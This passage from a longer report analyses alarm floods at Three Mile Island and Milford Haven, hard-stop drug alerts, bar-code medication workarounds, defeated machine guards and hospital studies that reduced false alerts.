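The industry had also failed to learn from a very similar incident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water, apparently because the level was rising. The reactor was at only 9% power, and somebody closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to give operators clear instructions. An engineer at another utility and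 an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised similar concerns, but none of these warnings led to new instructions for operators.

The President's Commission listed the control room fourth in its account of the accident. Besides the alarm flood, the operators had to deal with important indicators on the back of the control panel and several instruments that went off scale. The control room displayed the pressure and temperature of the reactor's water, but no instrument combined them to show that the water was boiling. The operators would have had to work this out while alarms were sounding. A better display would have helped even with the same number of alarms.

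The plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. An operator also complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility did nothing. Members of the President's Commission disagreed on whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all thought a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage. They did not estimate how much of the benefit would have come from fewer alarms.

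### Milford Haven, 24 July 1994

The accident at Milford Haven began on a Sunday morning, when a thunderstorm disturbed several parts of the refinery. Lightning started a fire at the unit that distilled crude oil. Staff shut down that unit and most of the others but kept running the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol.

Liquid from the cracker passed through a vessel called the debutaniser, which separates butane from petrol. The valve at the vessel's outlet had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Operators kept sending liquid into the vessel, and it had no normal way out. When the vessel filled, liquid escaped through the pressure-relief system into the flare line, a pipe that carries unwanted gas to a tall stack where it burns.

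A drum on the flare line catches any liquid, so that only gas reaches the stack. The drum overfilled, liquid entered an outlet pipe designed for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour escaped, ignited about 110 metres away and exploded, around five hours after the first disturbances. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the explosion also disabled the flare system. Firefighters therefore kept nearby vessels cool and let the fires burn until Tuesday evening.

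The explosion injured 26 people but killed nobody, because few people were on site that Sunday afternoon. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020), a summary for engineers, puts the cost at $154 million. The refinery was shut for nine weeks and took another nine to return to full capacity.

### An alarm every two to three seconds

The control system at Milford Haven had 2,040 alarms, about 1,775 of them high priority. During the upset, an alarm sounded every two to three seconds. The official investigators counted 275 in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion. They had to count from a single alarm journal, one of the system's 16 stored logs, because four of the logs had lost their data, so the true number may have been higher.

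Even 275 alarms in 10.7 minutes is a rate of about 257 every ten minutes, over 25 times the usual threshold for a flood. At 49 seconds each, they would have taken one operator about 3 hours and 45 minutes to deal with. Working without a pause for the 10.7 minutes, one operator could have dealt with about 13 alarms and two operators with about 26, less than a tenth of the total.

The alarms' priorities were little help. If the alarms that sounded were a typical mix, about 239 of the 275 (87%) were high priority, so ignoring the rest would have spared operators only about 36.

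At 12.56, about 25 minutes before the explosion, an alarm sounded for a high liquid level in the flare drum. It was a direct warning of the accident, and an operator could have taken a specific action in response, but there is no evidence that anyone saw it. If alarms arrived every two to three seconds throughout those 25 minutes, another 500 to 750 followed it.

### The change to the flare drum

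The alarm mattered so much because of a change the refinery had made in 1991. Before then, whenever liquid built up in the drum, pumps automatically sent it at a high rate to storage tanks for waste oil. After the change, the liquid was returned to the process at a much lower rate. According to Marsh, the change was meant to lose less oil and reduce the cost of reprocessing it. An operator now had to start high-rate pumping by hand when the drum's alarm sounded.

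The change replaced an automatic safeguard with one that depended on the operator noticing an alarm. HSE found that the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

Even a careful assessment could have underestimated the risk. Suppose that an automatic pump fails to start one time in 100, and that an operator in a quiet control room misses one alarm in ten. Replacing the pump with the operator then seems to make failure ten times as likely. But a flare drum tends to fill during a serious upset, which also sets off many other alarms. If an operator misses nine alarms in ten during an alarm flood, failure is 90 times as likely. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an analyst needs to know how often operators miss an alarm in the conditions that set it off, rather than how often they miss alarms on average.

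Alarm floods are a particular problem for the common assumption, which Atkinson criticised, that an operator fails to respond one time in ten. That assumption treats the alarm and the accident as independent, but the same fault can fill the drum and hide the alarm that warns of it.

### Other causes at Milford Haven

HSE listed alarms as one of several causes. Poor maintenance had left the plant with faulty valves and instruments. The control screens gave no overview of the process, so operators had to piece one together from separate displays. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

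The lack of an overview may have mattered as much as the number of alarms. If more liquid flows into a vessel than out of it, the vessel must be filling, whatever the control system indicates about the outlet valve. A screen that compared the two flows could have revealed the stuck valve. Marsh recommends that control screens include this kind of balance.

Marsh names the rupture of a corroded pipe bend as the basic cause of the explosion, while the official investigators did not count corrosion as a direct cause. HSE's summary attributes the explosion to a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems during the upset. The disagreement has little bearing on the role of the alarms, because in both accounts the pipe broke after liquid had entered it, and an operator who emptied the drum in time would have kept the liquid out.

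### Overload and learned distrust

The two accidents illustrate two of the reasons people fail to respond to alarms. At Milford Haven the problem was mainly overload, which developed within minutes. There is no sign that the operators had learned to disregard the flare-drum alarm in particular. Alarms were arriving every two to three seconds, so they may never have read it.

The crew at Three Mile Island had learned over weeks to distrust the drain-pipe temperature. That distrust did not depend on the rate of alarms, so it remained when the rate fell. Even in a silent control room, they could have explained the temperature by the leak.

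The remedies therefore differ. Better priorities and fewer alarms would have made the flare-drum alarm easier to find, but they would not have made Zewe's crew believe the drain-pipe temperature. For the crew to believe it, the plant needed to repair the leaking valve, so that a hot pipe was unusual again, or to show how far the temperature had moved from its normal level. Repairing the valve would have done little about the 100 other alarms.

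An alarm flood can also make distrust harder to correct, because it leaves operators little time for checks. At Three Mile Island, the crew may have relied on the familiar explanation for the hot pipe partly because they had so much else to explain. Zewe's account of the temperature does not mention the alarms, so the evidence can't show this.

Both crews also had an instrument that misled them about the position of a valve. At Three Mile Island, a light suggested that the relief valve was closed when it was open. At Milford Haven, the control system showed the outlet valve as open when it was closed. These faults were closer to missed alarms than to false alarms, because they reassured the operators when something was wrong. They also made accurate alarms harder to interpret, since those alarms did not fit what the operators thought was happening.

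### Recommendations and regulation

The most far-reaching recommendation on alarms in the 1997 official report on Milford Haven was that ultimate plant safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Under this principle, an alarm can give operators a chance to fix a problem early, but another safeguard has to prevent a disaster if they don't. The old automatic pumping system at the flare drum was such a safeguard.

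Marsh recommends that engineers give priority to safety-critical alarms that need an immediate response, write down the response for each, and limit the total to what one operator can monitor. It also recommends a formal hazard analysis of every modification, including emergency ones, and a critical high-level alarm on flare drums that promptly triggers liquid removal, fast enough to prevent overflow.

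The accident led to much of the current guidance on industrial alarms. Under HSE's principles for alarm management, alarm limits should leave operators enough time to carry out the planned response before the situation gets worse, and the alarm system should allow for people's limitations. The principles set no maximum number of alarms, so plants that want a numerical target have to take one from industry guides such as EEMUA's.

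In the United States, the NRC responded to Three Mile Island by requiring a detailed design review of every commercial reactor's control room, whether the reactor was operating or under construction. The reviews covered the usefulness of the alarm system, as well as the layout, displays and lighting. The NRC also required a console that shows the most important safety measurements together, and instruments to detect the water level in reactors like the one at Three Mile Island. These changes provided some of the information that the crew had lacked during the accident.

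Plants were slow to meet the console requirement. NRC staff evaluated the consoles at 57 reactors and found that a large percentage did not meet the requirements. The agency sent plants its findings in 1989, ten years after the accident.

Alarms got less attention. The NRC's action plan included a separate item on how operators use lights, alarms and warning panels, but the agency closed it with no new requirements after a contractor studied the subject. Alarm floods so remained one topic among many in the control room reviews, although the President's Commission had singled out the inability to suppress unimportant alarms.

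Another item, on systems that show operators when safety equipment is out of service, might have helped with the shut feedwater valves. The NRC assumed that such a system would reduce operator error by about 2% on average across operating plants and cost about $645,000 per plant. For one representative reactor, it calculated that the chance of a core melt would fall by less than one in a million per year. It gave the item medium priority and closed it with no new requirements.

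The calculation depended heavily on the assumed 2%. NRC staff acknowledged that the real improvement could vary widely, from a noticeable reduction in errors at some plants to none at others. They also said it was extremely hard to quantify the benefits of software that would diagnose disturbances for the operator. Engineers could price the cables and panels much more precisely than the human errors the equipment might prevent. The same problem would arise in a cost-benefit analysis of reducing the number of alarms.

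### How far to blame the alarms

Alarm floods are too common to explain a disaster by themselves. Most of the consoles that Reising and Montgomery examined had at least one ten-minute period with more than 100 alarms, and nearly all such floods presumably end without an explosion or a damaged reactor. The accident reports can show how two floods that came before disasters hindered people, but they cannot show how much the floods raised the chance of an accident, because they do not compare them with similar upsets in which operators coped.

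After an accident, investigators know which alarms mattered. The flare-drum alarm at 12.56 stands out in a report on a flare-drum accident, but for the operators it was one line among hundreds, and a different fault would have made another line important. Judging how easy the flare-drum alarm was to overlook therefore means considering all the alarms, which the investigators' count of 275 makes possible.

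The evidence that the alarm flood caused the core damage at Three Mile Island is fairly weak. The operators cut back the emergency water because they misunderstood the pressurizer level, a mistake their training encouraged. Operators at Davis-Besse had made much the same mistake in 1977. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the rule the Three Mile Island operators were following or the indicator light that misled them.

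Like the operators who had faced the first alarms, the supervisors and engineers who later took charge struggled to understand the accident. George Kunder, the unit's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 a.m. He noticed that the pressurizer level was very high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen. This was an important clue, but he did not conclude that the reactor was losing water through the relief valve.

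It is less clear who thought of closing the block valve. Leland Rogers, Babcock & Wilcox's site representative, testified that he asked about it in a telephone conference shortly after 6 a.m. and soon heard that it was shut. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to try. Rogers and the supervisor would not have spent the previous two hours in the control room, which may have helped them see the problem afresh. But if Frederick's other explanation is right, the crew could have stopped the leak without anyone diagnosing it.

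The flood still made the crew's work harder. It was under way when they cut back the water, and the printer ran late, which made it difficult to reconstruct events afterwards. Faust's testimony is direct evidence that at least one operator found the panel useless. The alarms were therefore probably a contributing cause, but less important than the training and the misleading light. The reports do not allow a more exact estimate.

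The evidence that an alarm flood contributed to the accident is stronger for Milford Haven than for Three Mile Island. The flare-drum alarm went off about 25 minutes before the explosion and called for a known action, starting the pumps. The flood is a good explanation of why nobody took it. But an operator in a quieter control room might still not have started the pumps in time, and the pumps might not have kept up with the liquid entering the drum. Staff could also have prevented the explosion by shutting down the cracker earlier in the day, a decision that did not depend on anyone seeing the flare-drum alarm.

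Automatic safeguards do not remove the need for good judgment. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island started without anyone having to answer an alarm, a principle the Milford Haven investigators later recommended. The operators then cut the pumps back by hand because they thought the system had too much water. Protecting the core required either a safeguard that the operators could not weaken at that moment or operators who understood why they should leave it alone.

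## What happens when the alarm can block the action

A safeguard that blocks an action, instead of warning against it, can prevent mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency pumps. Some hospitals block certain drug orders, and many require nurses to scan bar codes before giving a medicine. Factories have long used interlocks that stop a machine when somebody opens its guard.

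Anyone who disagrees with a block has to ask for an exception, get the same result another way or defeat the device. A false alarm also does more harm here than at a soft stop, which takes only a few seconds to override, because it delays or prevents something that a patient or a production line needed.

The detector in the earlier worked example flagged 95 dangerous cases and 4,995 safe ones. As a hard stop, it would refuse about 53 safe actions for every dangerous one. Let q be the share of refusals that are right, L the loss when a hazard gets through and D the loss from refusing a safe action. Blocking every flagged case is better than letting them all through only if

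L / D > (1 − q) / q

With this detector, blocking does more good than harm only if a hazard is more than 53 times as bad as refusing a safe action. If half of the refusals were correct, the hazard would only have to be worse than a wrong refusal. The threshold is higher when the alternative is a soft stop, because people already heed some soft stops.

### A block on one drug combination

The main trial of a block in prescribing tested an alert about warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. The combination was a good candidate for a block because patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In a Penn Medicine press release, the lead researcher Brian Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". Pharmacists at the University of Pennsylvania's main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the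 two together, but some went ahead anyway.

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a new alert that blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians had to stop the antibiotic before ordering warfarin, or phone the pharmacy to order the antibiotic for a patient already on warfarin. They could bypass the alert without a pharmacist only by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. Because of this exception, the researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop".

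The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians (1,872 resident physicians and 99 nurse practitioners) to the new alert or to the usual phone call. In the phone-call group, they counted the orders that would have set off the alert. They defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within 10 minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
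|---|---|---|
| Clinicians assigned | 985 | 986 |
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired responses | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

With the block, the share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds of reordering were 88% lower (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Strom and Schinnar write that clinicians were "88% less likely" to reorder, which overstates the difference because 88% is the reduction in odds, not in probability.

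Half is still a large effect for a drug alert, but it may be an overestimate, since a pharmacist's phone call could come more than 10 minutes after the order and so not count. Even with the block, clinicians reordered after 83 of the 194 alerts, and they gave the pneumonia reason for only seven. The other 76 could be orders that a pharmacist allowed or repeated attempts that the software refused again. Repeated attempts would help explain why there were almost four alerts per patient.

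Clinicians gave the desired response most often in the first three months, then steadily less often. The two groups still differed at the end. Habituation could explain the decline, but clinicians may also have learned how to obtain an exception, and those most easily persuaded may have stopped ordering the combination.

### The four delays and the end of the trial

The university's ethics board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical. It was so sure that the alert would work that it worried about withholding it from half of the clinicians. It approved the trial on condition that the researchers check each month for harm, in the form of delays to the antibiotic or accidental interruptions of warfarin. They found four cases, all in the group with the block:

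- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic that should have protected against infection.
- One patient received warfarin a day late.
- Another received warfarin three days late.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the board judged the delays serious enough to stop the alert. The trial ended in February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, and the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year there still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

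Four of the 52 patients whose orders set off the block is about 8%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The researchers were looking for delays caused by the alert, and the published results do not show whether some patients in the other group also got the antibiotic late, for example because a phone call persuaded a doctor to wait.

The trial's main measure counts an abandoned order as a desired response whether the doctor avoided a dangerous combination or gave up on a drug the patient needed. Some of the four delays may therefore be among the 111 successes. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm. To find out, someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs and count how many bled.

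### Other hard stops

Powers and colleagues collected 32 studies of hard stops in their 2018 review. TechTarget's news article on the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, reports that 11 of the 15 studies that measured how care was delivered found an improvement, such as fewer unnecessary scans for back pain. About half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit, such as fewer blood clots in injured patients. These counts don't show how large the benefits were.

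Only four studies compared a hard stop with a soft one, and three found that the hard stop worked better. In the fourth, which examined reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, the two kinds of alert did equally well. None compared how often patients came to harm, so the review cannot show whether delays like those in Philadelphia are common.

Ten studies reported what users thought, and three found that users disliked the block and got around it. In one, a note template would not let doctors continue until they recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Doctors said that they avoided the template, and they recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false values to stay below the threshold that would trigger the block. In the third, many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even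 if that left inaccurate or contradictory records. Hospitals where users accepted the block mostly credited involving users early and making quick changes in response to complaints. One study attributed users' acceptance to how rarely the block appeared.

A block on repeated laboratory tests had much better results than the warfarin alert. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that doctors phoned the laboratory to override only 3% of the refusals, and that the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, before subtracting the cost of the doctors' time on the phone. Most refusals were probably right, because the software can recognise a duplicate from the order list alone and most accidental repeats are useless to the patient. The low override rate doesn't prove this, though, since some doctors may have wanted a repeat test and decided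 it was not worth a phone call.

Newer trials have added little. The 2025 review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* still cites the Philadelphia trial as the warning about blocks. Only two of its 13 randomised trials kept the assignments hidden until each participant had entered the trial, a basic protection against bias.

### Bar-code checks on medicines

In a hospital with bar-code checks, a nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. The software compares both with the patient's orders and raises an alert if the drug, dose, patient or time doesn't match. The alert blocks the process until the nurse corrects the mistake or overrides the alert by giving a reason, which doesn't require anyone's permission.

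Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how nurses used these checks from 2003 to 2006 at a 470-bed hospital in the US Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast. They observed 62 medication rounds, shadowed 31 nurses and interviewed 29. They also attended staff meetings, helped one hospital list ways the process could fail, and analysed a month of override logs from the East Coast hospitals.

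Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround to bar-code scanning of medicines. In seven, nurses or doctors skipped a step, such as scanning the patient's wristband. In another, they recorded a dose before the patient had taken it. The other seven involved a changed or added step, such as muting the device so that it would not wake patients. The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, 12 of them in how the hospital organised its work and 11 in the technology. Batteries failed, carts did not fit through doors, and wristbands got wet or torn. Labels reminding staff to scan the bar code covered the bar codes on some medicines. The pharmacy might send two 20-milligram tablets for a 40-milligram dose when the scanner would accept only a 40-milligram tablet.

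In the month of logs, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded (31,772 of 307,698) and 4.2% of the patient identifications (6,035 of 142,203). These rates can't be compared with the roughly 80% for drug-interaction alerts, because they are shares of all doses or identifications, including those that triggered no alert. Over a later year, the same hospitals counted 23,828 alerts after which a nurse apparently changed course, or about 2,000 a month. If the two periods were similar, nurses went ahead in about 95% of the cases where the check did not pass.

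Nurses seem to have made few of these overrides because they disagreed with a warning about the wrong drug. For 77% of the medicine overrides, the nurse's only explanation was that the bar code would not scan. Another 16% involved a missing or damaged bar code. Most refusals therefore probably came from a fault in the check rather than an error by the nurse. But "would not scan" is an easy reason to give in a hurry, and the logs can't show how often it was true.

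The check also caught real mismatches, with 23,828 corrected alerts, or nearly four for every 1,000 scans. A hospital that removed the check because of the overrides would lose those corrections.

### How the record can show a check that did not happen

Systems record overrides but miss many workarounds. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' bar codes on carts, doorjambs or their own belts and scanned those to save trips to the bedside. The software then confirmed that the drug matched the patient's orders, but it could not detect that the scan had happened in a corridor or verify that the right patient received the drug.

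| What staff did | What the record showed | What remained unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned a copy of the patient's bar code | Correct patient | Who received the drug |
| Scanned one package several times | Every package correct | The drug and strength in the other packages |
| Recorded a dose in advance | Dose given | Whether the patient took it |
| Gave part of a syringe but recorded all of it | Full dose given | How much the patient received |
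| Confirmed a colleague's drug without looking | Two nurses agreed | Whether the drug and dose were right |

Such a record is worse than a documented override, because a doctor who reads it later has no reason to doubt it. It also makes the device look more effective than it is, since each copied bar code turns a scan that might have failed into one that succeeds. A hospital that judged its system by the override rate could mistake the spread of copied bar codes for an improvement.

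Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround, but override logs contributed evidence for only three. They found the others by watching nurses, talking to staff or analysing how the process could fail. They cannot say how often each workaround happened or whether it hurt anyone. The nurses knew they were being observed, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual.

Some workarounds were in the patient's interest. A nurse may skip the scan to give an urgent drug or let a sleeping patient rest. None was malicious, and Koppel and colleagues doubt that more rules would stop them. They recommend that hospitals fix the causes, on the principle that "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it". Changes to the software and hospital policies reduced several workarounds during the study.

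Workarounds become hard to see once they are routine. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a bulletin for hospitals, notes that staff can come to accept them as normal, but also that they are useful evidence of flaws in a system. The problem has outlasted the early devices. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes an observational study by Mulac and others that found trouble with bar-code checks was still widespread.

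### Machine guards in German factories

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) wrote the report *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* for Germany's accident insurers after accident investigations suggested that workers often disabled guards and other protective devices on purpose. Nobody had reliable figures for how common this was or knew why workers did it.

The insurers surveyed about 1,000 experts, mainly in metalworking companies, in 2004 and 2005. DGUV, the insurers' national association, reports that workers had temporarily or permanently defeated the protection on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines to make the work simpler or faster. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), from a German body that works on safety standards, applies the 37% to protective devices instead. These are different measures, because a machine can have several devices and is counted if any one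 of them is defeated. Either way, the figure comes from experts' estimates, not from inspections of a random sample of machines.

Interlock defeat was also common on newer machines, so old equipment does not explain it. KANBrief attributes much of it to machines that offer no safe way to do certain jobs, such as setting up, adjusting or finding a fault. A technician may need to watch a part move to adjust it, but the interlock allows movement only with the guard closed. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), an article for German industry, likewise says that most defeat stems from protection that does not fit the work. Workers see such protection as harassment because it makes ordinary tasks harder or even impossible.

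In these refusals, the interlock correctly stops a dangerous moving part behind an open guard. But the job still has to get done, and if the machine has no slow or otherwise safe mode for doing it, the worker may defeat the interlock to finish.

According to IFA, the insurers' research institute, the 2006 study remained the only systematic one on the subject. IFA ran a shorter survey between late 2019 and summer 2022. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary, reports that workers had tampered with the protection on more than a quarter of machines, that this caused an estimated 10,000 injuries a year, some fatal, and that company managers mostly tolerated it. The fall from 37% to about a quarter is weak evidence of progress, because the second survey's 839 respondents came through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and people with a strong interest in the subject were probably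 more likely to take part.

It matters when managers tolerate defeated guards, because a guard can then stay off without the next worker knowing, like a disabled alarm in a control room. A nurse who habitually scans copied bar codes also removes the check for every patient on the round, including any who is about to get the wrong drug.

### Compliance and workarounds

How much harm a block does therefore depends heavily on how often its refusals are right. If most are right, people have little reason to fight the block, and it stops actions that a soft stop would let through. The block on duplicate tests seems to be an example. If most are wrong, people still have to get their work done, so those who would have overridden a soft stop make phone calls, enter false information or defeat the device instead. The log then records fewer overrides even though people bypass the safeguard just as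 often.

Bar-code checks also took up nurses' time on doses that passed, and slow procedures were a probable cause of 14 of the 15 workarounds. Nurses might have kept copies of bar codes on their belts even if the scanner had never refused a correct drug. How easily staff can get an exception also matters. A pharmacist who answers the phone at once can undo a wrong refusal in minutes. A three-day delay suggests that nobody noticed the refusal or asked for an exception.

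The evidence that blocks reduce the actions they target is stronger than the evidence that wrong refusals drive people to hidden workarounds. The Philadelphia trial, a randomised comparison, shows that a block can greatly reduce orders for one drug combination. The bar-code study and the German surveys show that people commonly get around safeguards that obstruct their work, but neither compared similar devices with different shares of wrong refusals. The link to wrong refusals is an inference from the causes that nurses and safety experts gave, and people may prefer to blame the equipment rather than their own impatience.

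Differences between the three settings also limit the comparison. A nurse can get past a scanner alone, a doctor in Philadelphia usually needed a pharmacist, and a worker who defeats a guard risks his own hands, which gives him a reason for caution that the others lack. So many workers apparently took that risk anyway that the pull of getting the job done seems strong, but this does not show how many would have complied with a better guard.

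A direct test would apply the same block to comparable groups and vary the share of refusals that are wrong. Observers would record what people do alongside the software logs, because the software cannot distinguish a bar code on a doorjamb from one on a patient's wrist.

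## What has reduced false alarms and overriding

A hard stop does the least harm when most of the actions it blocks should be blocked, and people have more reason to read soft stops when most of them matter. Hospitals and plants have therefore tried to improve the alarms themselves by changing what triggers them, which ones reach staff, and how they look.

Most studies of these changes report fewer alarms or a higher acceptance rate, but neither result shows that anyone is safer. A hospital could raise its acceptance rate to 100% by deleting every alert except one that doctors always obey. A full test would also count the real hazards that the old alarm caught and the new one misses, which few studies have done.

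### Matching the alert to the patient

University Hospitals Leuven has since narrowed the 14-day window that caused many of its useless interaction alerts. *Impact of Tailored Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Van De Sijpe, Walgraeve and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hospital gave 27 frequent alerts their own time windows, based on how the drugs interact, how long they stay in the body and which one the doctor prescribed first. For a blood-thinning tablet such as Xarelto, the window is 12 hours after a heparin injection and four days after warfarin. The software no longer raises an alert when a patient has a heparin injection at 8 a.m. on Tuesday and correctly switches to Xarelto at 8 a.m. on Wednesday.

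*The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), the journal article on the same change, compares randomly chosen days before and after it. Alerts fell from 9.8 per 100 prescriptions (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 11.1) to 6.3 (5.4 to 7.2), about 201 fewer a day. The researchers also tested the new windows' sensitivity, the share of real interactions that still set off an alert, and report no loss. They call all 201 false positives, which is correct only if the new windows catch every overlap that matters.

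Most alerts can still be false even with better windows. Only about 1% of Leuven's overridden blood-thinner alerts involved a real overlap. If the new windows removed 90% of the false alerts and kept all the real ones, about 10% of the remaining alerts would be real.

Filtering alerts by laboratory results can remove more of them than using time windows. *Evaluation of context-specific alerts for potassium-increasing drug-drug interactions* (2019) describes a change to the alert software at UZ Brussel, a university hospital. Some drug combinations raise the level of potassium in the blood, which can stop the heart. The old software always showed doctors a warning not to combine these drugs. The new software checked the patient's recent potassium results and then showed the same warning, advice to monitor potassium, or no alert.

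The new rules hid 92.8% of the alerts, and doctors accepted 86.5% of the rest, up from 5.7% before. Part of this rise comes from a new definition of acceptance. Prescribing both drugs and then monitoring the patient's potassium counted as an override under the old rules, but as acceptance under the new ones if the alert advised monitoring. The increase was also smaller, from 24.4% to 87.6%, when the researchers counted a warning against the combination as accepted if the patient never received both drugs.

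Unlike most studies of this kind, the Brussels study measured how many patients developed the hazard, high potassium. The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that the change had not compromised safety. But the study was too small to rule out serious harm. The odds ratio was 1.09, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 6.92, so the true odds could have been 83% lower or nearly seven times higher.

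Showing a laboratory result in the alert without using it to decide whether the alert appears seems to do less. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* lists a randomised trial of this in primary care. Doctors accepted only 16.4% of the 2,140 alerts, and accepted them less often when the text showed potassium levels linked to the danger.

### Delays, deadbands and personal limits

Plant and bedside alarms usually depend on a continuous measurement, so engineers can require the reading to stay past its limit for some time before the alarm sounds. For example, suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 90%, and a ripple pushes the reading from 89.8% to 90.2% every ten seconds, keeping it above 90% for five seconds. Without a delay, the alarm sounds six times a minute. With an eight-second delay, the ripples never set it off, because none keeps the reading above 90% that long.

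The delay does little harm if the tank then begins to fill by one percentage point a minute. After about 12 seconds, even the low point of each ripple is above 90%, and the alarm sounds at most eight seconds later. The operator loses about 20 seconds of the ten minutes before the tank overflows. The same delay could be far too long where pressure can burst a vessel in 15 seconds.

With a deadband, the alarm would instead sound once and stay on, so the operator would learn that the tank is close to its limit. With only the delay, the operator hears nothing while the level hovers there.

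Delaying bedside alarms could prevent a very large share of them. In the Kenyan newborn unit, a 30-second delay would have prevented about 492,000 oxygen alarms, though the count does not show how many of the short dips in oxygen mattered. At the University of California, San Francisco, the same delay would have silenced most of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but the 12 life-threatening ones would have sounded 30 seconds late.

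Nurses can also set limits for the individual patient, which would probably have stopped most of the alarms from the San Francisco patient with an irregular heart rhythm. But a higher heart-rate limit could be dangerous for the next patient in that bed, whose heart might normally beat 70 times a minute, so personal limits need to be reset when the patient leaves.

### Deciding which alarms to keep

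Engineers can review a plant's alarms one at a time, a process the industry calls rationalisation. For each alarm they write down the cause, the consequence if nobody responds and the action the operator should take. The table applies this to some of the alarms described earlier.

| Alarm | Cause | Consequence if ignored | Operator's action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low flow at a spare pump | The pump is off on purpose | None | None | Sound only when the pump should be running |
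| Pump stopped, low flow and low outlet pressure | One pump has failed | Loss of flow | Start the spare pump | Merge into one alarm |
| Routine stage finished | Normal operation | None | None | Move to the log |
| High liquid level in a flare drum | Liquid arrives faster than it drains | Liquid enters a pipe meant for gas | Start high-rate pumping | Keep, with high priority |

Reviewers should also check whether the operator would have time to take the action in the conditions that set off the alarm. At Milford Haven, this check would have given a reason to keep the automatic pumps.

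Since a few sources often cause most of the alarms, a review can start with them. If ten sources produce 80% of a console's alarms, fixing all ten would cut the rate from five alarms every ten minutes, the average in the 1998 British survey, to one. This is a calculation, not a measured result, and it applies to normal running, because the alarms in a flood may be different ones. A single plant also has too few serious accidents for its own record to show whether a review made it safer.

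Hospitals often remove a whole type of alert at once. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* describes a hospital that dropped two types it judged not critical to patient safety, one of which only described a drug as "powerful" and required no action from doctors.

Removing interaction alerts is riskier. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change, which had almost the same number of drug orders. The last two rows cover only orders that set off a single alert, so it is clear which alert the doctor was responding to.

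| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Orders with alerts that the doctor cancelled | 5.3% | 7.4% |
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but doctors accepted 223 fewer of them. Whether this harmed patients depends on how many of those 223 cancellations would have prevented harm, which the researchers did not measure.

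The higher rate does not prove that doctors paid more attention either. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, and the number of severe alerts was steady, removing the intermediate ones would produce the same figures without any change in behaviour. There is also no sign that having fewer alerts made doctors heed the other types, since acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

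In March 2016, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston turned off its least severe drug interaction alerts, which halved the total. Acceptance of the most severe alerts then rose from 9.1% to 12.7%. This is fairly direct evidence of alert fatigue, because the rules for the severe alerts had not changed. Doctors still overrode 87% of the most severe alerts, which suggests that alert volume explains only a small part of overriding.

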